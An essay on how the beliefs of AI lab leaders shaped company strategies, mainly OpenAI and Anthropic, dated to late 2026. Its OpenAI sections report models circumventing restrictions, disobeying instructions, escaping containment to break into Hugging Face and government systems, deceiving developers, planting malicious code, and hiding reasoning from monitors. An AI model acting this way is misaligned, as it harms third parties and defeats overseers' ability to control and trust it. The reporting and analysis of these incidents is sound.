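# How the beliefs of AI lab leaders shaped their companies' strategies

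## The labs, their shared origins and how a belief can become a strategy

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all train large artificial intelligence (AI) models by broadly similar methods, but some publish their models for anyone to copy while others keep them private and sell access. They also differ in how fast they release models, what research they pay for and which laws they want. Their leaders usually explain these choices by their beliefs about how AI will develop, what could go wrong and who should control it. How much these beliefs explain is disputed. Money, competition and law also affect the decisions, and management scholars disagree about how much any chief executive's convictions influence a large firm.

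### Basic terms

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. A frontier model is among the most capable of its day, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test, so two leaders who both call AGI "close" may mean different things. Both raise the problem of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people want. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, NPR's Kaste asks how companies would keep something smarter than us on our side if they built it.

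Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or a licensed host. A lab that releases open weights publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The labs disagree over this choice in large part because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Executives often call open-weight models "open source", although that term strictly covers more than the weights.

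### The eight labs in late 2026

| Lab | Founded | Leader | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman | Iterative deployment: releasing successive models so that the company and society learn from each before the next |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei | Building closed models at the frontier in the name of safety |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, with Demis Hassabis as chair | Scientific research alongside the Gemini models in Google's products |
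| Meta | 2004; its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | A mix of closed models and open weights |
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch | Open weights, and a European alternative to American suppliers |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | Speed, now as part of the rocket company SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Open weights from a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Open weights for its Kimi models, from a Chinese start-up with outside investors |

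Several of these entries would have looked different a year earlier. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he gave up daily management to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would take over. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion. It has since released three versions of its Grok model in under eleven weeks. Musk set the public release of Grok 4.5 for 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, going by the date of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7 on 21 September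 (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

### How the labs arose in reaction to one another

The labs' shared history begins before any of them was founded, on a 1990s mailing list of Extropians, technological optimists who hoped to outgrow the biological and political limits on human life. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* names three members who mattered later: Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager who wanted to reach the singularity (the point where machine intelligence escapes human control or understanding) as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to make such an intelligence friendly, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The community that formed around his writing, LessWrong, took AGI seriously when few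 others did.

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to his statement in DeepMind (2019). He needed an investor who would take the idea seriously. *DeepMind and Google* reports that he spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, mainly to get one minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a halt to AI development, introduced them at a party afterwards, and Thiel invested within weeks, according to Justen.

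Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a counterweight. Altman had written to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", as quoted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk was worried partly about DeepMind's leader, Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described Musk as concerned that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

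The pattern then repeated inside OpenAI. Seven senior staff, who reportedly did not trust its leadership on safety, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with Altman, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* counts twelve co-founders, about half of whom had left by February 2026.

The people behind these splits reasoned in much the same way. They believed that the technology was coming whatever anyone did, that the people in the lead were the wrong ones to control it, and that someone better should therefore get there first. One difficulty with this argument is that every group that acted on it added another competitor, which gave the next group more reason to hurry.

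The labs also had investors in common. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, held about 1% of DeepMind through his investment fund, though he took no part in its first round, as he pointed out in a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among Anthropic's early backers. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of the research on AI risk, invested in Anthropic in 2021. (Justen, who reports this, discloses working for a journalism centre that the same fortune helps to fund.) The labs' leaders had ideas in common too. Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group before OpenAI existed, and in 2023 the heads of the three rival labs, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, all signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside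 pandemics and nuclear war.

Only half of the eight labs share these origins. Meta was a large advertising business long before it had a position on AGI. Mistral's founders had been researchers at Meta and DeepMind, so they knew the arguments, but they set up in Paris to serve European customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed in China under different pressures. An explanation based on quarrels among a few friends in California and London may not apply to these labs.

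### Three kinds of belief

A leader's worldview, in the sense used here, is a set of linked beliefs about three matters.

Leaders disagree about how AI will develop. It might improve gradually, giving institutions years to adapt, or suddenly, in what researchers call a hard takeoff. The sudden case is usually explained by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Leaders also disagree about the scaling hypothesis, which holds that broadly the same methods will lead to AGI if given more computing power, data and parameters. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a distillation of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, credits Altman with an unshakable belief in scaling and describes Hassabis as deeply sceptical of it. A leader who believes in scaling raises as much money as possible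 for chips, while one who doubts it keeps some of the money for other lines of research.

Another is what the main danger is. Four candidates recur:

- misuse, where a person turns a capable model to crime or weapons;
- loss of control, where the system itself pursues ends nobody chose;
- concentrated power, where one company, state or individual commands a technology nobody else can match;
- falling behind, where a less scrupulous rival gets there first.

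Most leaders mention all of these dangers but rank them differently. VandeHei thinks Amodei sees himself as building something like the atomic bomb ahead of reckless competitors, a view that combines the fear of losing control of AI with the fear of falling behind. Hassabis, speaking at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), said he feared a "race to the bottom" among the labs. Zuckerberg's stated concern is that a handful of companies will control powerful AI.

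The leaders also differ on who should hold the technology. In his 2015 email, Altman proposed a nonprofit through which it would belong to the world. VandeHei writes that Hassabis expected scientists and global leaders to govern a single lab, which would show its work to the public only after solving the big problems. Zuckerberg favors open weights for everyone.

These beliefs depend on one another, as a January 2016 email from Sutskever to Musk shows. The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), summarises a blog post against open AI research. The argument assumes that takeoff is sudden and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, a lab that publishes everything gives its methods to whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples, and that person's system pulls ahead before anyone can respond. The argument is much weaker if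 progress is gradual, because many holders of similar systems can then watch and check one another, and openness starts to look like a protection against concentrated power. Arguments about who should have AI therefore often depend on how fast it will advance.

### Five channels from belief to strategy

Strategy here means the lasting pattern in what a lab builds, releases, withholds, funds and lobbies for. A leader's belief has to influence that pattern to become strategy, and expressing it in an interview is not enough.

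**Legal structure** is the most durable route, because it binds people who do not share the founder's views. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law therefore requires it to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of those its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. On other shareholder votes, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust. If so, the structure protects the founders' beliefs more firmly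 than it protects the charter's stated purpose.

A founder's view of the competition affects how much money they think they need and whom they seek it from. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported, from emails OpenAI published in response to Musk's lawsuit, that Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google or Facebook were spending. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. The lab kept its ambition even though donations fell short, which left a gap for commercial investors to fill.

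VandeHei reports that Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project. The gift proves little by itself, but a company that presents the job this way will tend to attract people who already think of AI as a weapon-like technology. Those employees make it harder for management to drop the idea.

**Research agenda.** When Hassabis stepped back, the software executive Dan Shipper said that Google needed to catch up in coding, but that Hassabis thought other directions, such as world models (systems that learn to simulate how an environment behaves), mattered more for his long-term goal, even if they counted for less in today's competition. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted the remark, but it is an outsider's guess, and Google did not attribute the change to late models. Still, it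 points to a limit on this channel, which is that the head of a subsidiary can pursue a private conviction about science only while the parent company is willing to pay for it.

**Release policy** is where outsiders see a belief most directly and misread it most easily. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models, with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued for American open-source AI. Nolan (2026) adds in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta planned to open the weights of its more capable Muse Spark 1.2. Only four months earlier, Meta had launched the original Muse Spark as a closed model.

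### Judging whether a leader means it

A leader's public statements are weak evidence of belief, because the same statement can attract researchers, reassure investors and influence legislators. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) made this point, arguing that commercial and national security motives lie behind the manifestos and testimony, as well as fears. What leaders say also depends on their audience. On its share-offering website, Anthropic quotes its founders on faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Mowshowitz argues that the accompanying S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much the company would give up for safety. A prospectus is still better evidence than a speech on matters such as voting rights, where a false statement carries legal liability, but its tone and emphasis are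 promotional, like those of other public statements.

Private messages are better evidence, especially those from the time of the decision. In the same January 2016 exchange, Hassabis complained that Musk, Altman and others were praising open-source AI in interviews. Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and that sharing everything was right for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Anyone who relied on the interviews would have mistaken a temporary policy for a principle. But people also write private messages to get something, and Hassabis was addressing a new competitor. In addition, many of the emails are public because one side in a lawsuit found them useful.

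Testimony under oath adds a penalty for lying and an opposing lawyer to test the story. But witnesses are describing what they thought a decade ago, and a great deal of money depends on their answers. A trial also doesn't always settle the question observers care about. Jurors in Musk's 2026 suit against OpenAI decided that he had sued too late and never ruled on his allegation that it had betrayed its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

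The best evidence that a belief shaped strategy is a decision that follows a leader's stated belief and visibly sacrifices money, speed or market position. A useful test is what someone who cared only about profit would have done in the same place. Anthropic's legal form partly passes, because Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares, though nobody will know the size of that discount until they trade. Meta's releases are harder to interpret. Its shares rose 6% on the day it introduced the closed Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), so departing from its stated belief did not hurt it with investors. Meta returned to open weights after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Nolan suggests the move may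 have been partly an attempt to regain momentum. A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to give away what it would struggle to sell. Zuckerberg may well believe everything in the essay, but the release cannot establish that he does, because it also suited Meta's position.

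## OpenAI: release early, learn and adjust

OpenAI releases new models sooner than many safety researchers would like, and its leaders cite two beliefs to defend this. The older one is that no single person or company should control AGI, so as many people as possible should be able to use it. The other is that AGI will arrive gradually, which lets a developer learn from each model's failures before building a stronger one. Both beliefs also suit OpenAI's commercial interests, so it is hard to tell how much they influence when it releases models.

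### No single controller

Altman's 2015 emails to Musk proposed a nonprofit lab that would reach AGI before Google did. Within two years the founders distrusted one another as they had distrusted Google. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit arm, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the structure under discussion would give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator, since Musk feared the same thing from Hassabis. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that Musk answered "I've had enough" and later suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla.

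Sutskever wrote this privately to Musk, whose money the lab needed, while the decision was still being made, so it is strong evidence of what he believed. Musk gave $38 million in the early years and then stopped. But the people who objected to Musk's control stood to keep control themselves, so they also had a self-interested reason to object. Altman gave the same account under oath in 2026, testifying that "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

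OpenAI's remedy for concentrated control of AI has changed more than its fear of it. In 2015 the remedy was a nonprofit. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set the goal of putting general AI into as many hands as possible, because otherwise a few companies might use and control superintelligence. But OpenAI's leading models are closed, and the company can change or withdraw access to them at any time. Altman partly acknowledges this problem when he writes that democratic processes, and not just the labs, should settle the key decisions about AI, but no such process yet decides which models OpenAI releases.

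### Scale, capital and the nonprofit

The founders also believed in scaling, a hunch that research on scaling laws later supported. Scaling was expensive for a charity, and by 2017 they were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. That December he warned them by email that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

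In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board had to put the mission before investors' interests. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the equity and the right to appoint the directors. Both changes brought in money for computing power and gave investors more of the gains that the nonprofit would otherwise have held.

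Altman admits that it looks weird to buy huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and he attributes the purchases to his belief in universal prosperity. He may be sincere, but a purely commercial company that believed in scaling would have bought just as much, so the spending is poor evidence of altruism.

Musk, who by then owned a competitor, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. His lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a shell once its staff and intellectual property moved to the subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself and had donated without conditions.

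The trial ended in May 2026, when a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had brought his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the case. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. They had the formal authority to do so because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. But nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back within days, while the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. Documents from the trial include texts in which Altman pleaded to attend board meetings and was refused, and Axios reports that OpenAI talked to Anthropic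 about a merger during those days. The episode showed that a board with a charitable duty could not enforce an unpopular decision once employees and a large investor opposed it. A board that wanted to stop a launch might face the same threat of staff leaving.

### How iterative deployment works

OpenAI usually gives a new model first to its own staff and a few chosen testers. It then sells access through ChatGPT and an interface for programmers. Because the model stays on OpenAI's servers, staff can watch for uses and misuse that their tests missed. They turn what they find into new tests, retrain the model, add filters and ban accounts. Meanwhile, schools, security teams and legislators get used to what the model can do while it is still fairly weak. OpenAI then repeats the process with a stronger model.

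OpenAI's defences against hackers are an example of how it fixes problems after release. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its safeguards with each launch after February 2026, when it first released a model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. It tests new models against every jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals) it has found. On one set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also staggered access, giving a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions before other security professionals got them.

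All this assumes that progress is continuous. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, labs could learn little from today's systems, and the best they could do would be to practise by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, labs can learn much of what they need to know about the next model from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

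The strategy may also come from Altman's time at Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises young start-ups. He started a company in its first class and ran the programme from 2014 to 2019. Its co-founder, Paul Graham, put "release early" first in a 2006 essay on the hardest lessons for start-ups, advising founders to get a first version out fast and improve it based on users' reactions. OpenAI's strategy closely resembles this advice, but the evidence for a link is circumstantial, and Altman himself traces iterative deployment to OpenAI's experience with one model, GPT-2. The analogy is also imperfect, because a start-up's bad first version mostly annoys a few customers, who can leave.

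How well the lessons from one release apply to the next depends on how much the system changes between them. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be such small changes from earlier ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several plausible jumps that have already happened. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided OpenAI uses it partly to work out when to stop.

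### GPT-2 and the quarrel over its history

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters at first, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied possible misuse. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in November, after OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

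In the 2025 text, OpenAI presented this episode as an example of the outsized caution that came with its old view of AGI as a sudden, discontinuous event. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who had worked closely on the release, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He wrote that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution was based on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He also saw a burden of proof taking shape under which the company should "just keep shipping" unless people with concerns have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

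Brundage is right about the events. The sequence of releases looks like the cycle OpenAI now recommends, and the 2025 text omits the stages, saying only that the company "initially didn't release the model". His argument about motive is also stronger, because the dangers OpenAI named in 2019 were ordinary abuses of a text generator. The company's version has some support, since its staff called the decision an experiment and expected stronger models to need similar restraint, which made it a kind of practice. But such practice makes just as much sense if stronger models arrive gradually.

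Brundage's charge about the burden of proof fits the GPT-2 passage better than it fits the document as a whole. Elsewhere OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and promised early measures against harms nobody had yet observed. Brundage was also defending his own work. A year later Altman moved closer to Brundage's view. He still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

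"Misplaced" is a judgement made with hindsight. As Mowshowitz points out, critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full weights at once, when nobody knew what people would do with them. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI find out that it was harmless before publishing the full weights, which it could not undo.

Keeping a model closed solves only part of that problem. OpenAI can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back a pathogen someone has designed with it or data someone has stolen. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them, and he called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". In the 2025 text, OpenAI said that some future models might be too risky for general release. It could then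 restrict them to trusted users or controlled settings, or publish only tools that the AI had produced. That is a sensible answer, but OpenAI would no longer learn from public use of the models whose mistakes would do the most harm.

### ChatGPT and the effect on rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and the response surprised its staff. Three months later, Altman explained the reasoning in an essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, and that a "tight feedback loop" of learning and careful iteration was the best way to handle deployment. He also argued for starting soon, because if AGI came early, there would be less spare computing power available for a sudden leap and the takeoff would probably be slower. His later efforts to build as many data centres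 as possible are hard to reconcile with that argument.

The launch taught the public a great deal, but it also made everyone else move faster. Mowshowitz calls it a starting gun that brought in far more use, interest and money. He adds that releases can help competitors copy a model and accustom the whole industry to shipping as soon as something is ready. These effects don't depend on whether progress is smooth or sudden, so OpenAI's 2025 remark that ChatGPT was a "Rorschach test" for people's views on that question doesn't answer the objection. If each release brings forward the next one, including rivals' releases, society is warned earlier but has less time to act.

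Google probably already had comparable chatbots in its labs and would have launched one eventually, as OpenAI's defenders can point out. This suggests that ChatGPT affected when the race happened more than whether it happened. But iterative deployment is meant mainly to provide time to adapt, and nobody has measured how much of that time ChatGPT provided or how much it removed.

Altman wrote in the 2023 essay that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous release. In 2026 the company had to decide whether the balance had shifted.

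### A model that OpenAI had to pause

The first public sign of trouble came from a model that customers could not use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a system built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When it hit a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models tended to give up. In one case, it posted results on a public website after staff had told it to report them only on an internal channel. In another, it took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome no one would have approved.

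The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so OpenAI paused internal access. Its staff built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. They also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can halt the work. When they replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged the rest to be of low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited internal use and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

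It supports the claim that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. It supports public release much less, because a lab that never released a product could have gone through the same cycle of use, failure and repair. Everyone who used the model, noticed the failures and judged the repairs worked for OpenAI. Outsiders got the full account only when the company chose to publish it, and society was not adapting in the meantime.

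A more serious incident happened during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman describes the episode as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. Releasing models in small steps offers no protection against this kind of harm to outsiders, because it occurs during internal testing, before release.

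OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reaches its top risk level, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August staff concluded that the upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company also extended its monitoring of models during training and testing, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models themselves.

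These were real sacrifices in a close race. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted its own measures were solid enough not to need a slowdown, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. But OpenAI had also just broken into another company's systems, and carrying on as before would also have had drawbacks.

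### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra kept within its authorised limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, because it had more control over the written reasoning that monitors read. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Outside testing had quickly found a problem that OpenAI's own results had not led anyone to expect, which is how iterative deployment should work, but customers had already been using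 the model for more than three weeks.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

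Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with accepting a commercial loss when it scrapped the model. The company lost a launch the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He doubts that the decision was a stunt to impress investors, since they had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. This makes the decision one of the better pieces of evidence that OpenAI's leaders mean what they say about stopping, but it isn't proof. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. Brockman, its president, was expected at a White House event for AI executives the next day. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions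 would have been a bad business decision that week, whatever OpenAI's leaders believed.

Jackson mainly objects that a private company was making the decision at all. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Altman, who was by then calling for an industry-wide slowdown, told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control it. On the day of the shelving, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Both standards are stricter than anything in the 2023 essay. But if OpenAI also judges whether it has met them, the public has to trust the same people whose incentives worried the founders in 2017.

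OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next Astra, on 17 November, only seven weeks after the shelving. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards in three stages: containing models during research, testing and watching them in internal use, and guarding against misuse and misbehaviour after public release. In 2019 and 2022, OpenAI's account of learning from deployment had begun with the third stage.

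## Anthropic: build at the frontier to make it safer

Anthropic's leaders think AI could end in catastrophe, and they build some of the most capable AI. They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so the world is safer if a careful company is at the frontier, where it can study the most dangerous systems and set standards that others copy. The argument depends on quantities nobody can measure, above all how much a careful competitor speeds up everyone else. It also implies that the company will sometimes give up money or part of its lead for safety, and outsiders can check whether it does.

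### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. In a polite farewell statement, Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come" (*Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*).

Amodei has since denied the popular explanations that he left OpenAI because he opposed its deal with Microsoft or because he disliked selling AI. He had himself helped to commercialise GPT-3. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said the disagreement was about how to introduce such a technology cautiously and honestly. He wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted and show that another kind of lab could work than to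 keep arguing.

His later accounts are blunter. In 2025, according to The Decoder, he said he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases without him. Business Today (2026) reports that he gave Bloomberg similar reasons, citing a different vision and a lack of trust. His private notes are consistent with these public accounts. In a line quoted by Tech Brew, he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

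A Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, also describes years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. The Amodeis later kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2020 Altman accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied, and the meeting turned into a shouting match. When Altman later came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

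These demands concerned authority, not safety tests or release dates. The safety explanation could still be true, because anyone who expects a company to control a dangerous technology has good reason to care who runs it and whether they keep their word. The investigation also relied on current and former employees of both companies, many of whom presumably favor one side in the dispute.

A memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI is the best evidence of what he wanted instead. In it, he distinguished "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market.

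### Amodei's beliefs and the atomic bomb

Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the fastest way to cure diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He therefore believes that not building AI would also be a loss.

Amodei also expects powerful AI soon. Several of Anthropic's founders helped work out the scaling laws in 2019, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) predicts that another year or two of the same trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

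Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's reasoning, gives two reasons to fear catastrophe. First, people may be unable to supervise a system that is more competent than they are and has its own goals, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Second, rapid progress could disrupt economies and the balance of power between countries, making it harder for developers to work carefully.

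But Amodei doesn't think disaster is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticises "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His strategy relies on the belief that developers can change the risk, because if the risk were fixed, it would not matter who built AI.

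Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work secret, drafted the letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project, and later fought to limit the bomb's use. VandeHei writes that Amodei has compared himself to Szilard, who decided that once physicists knew how to make the weapon, America had to build it or lose to Nazi Germany.

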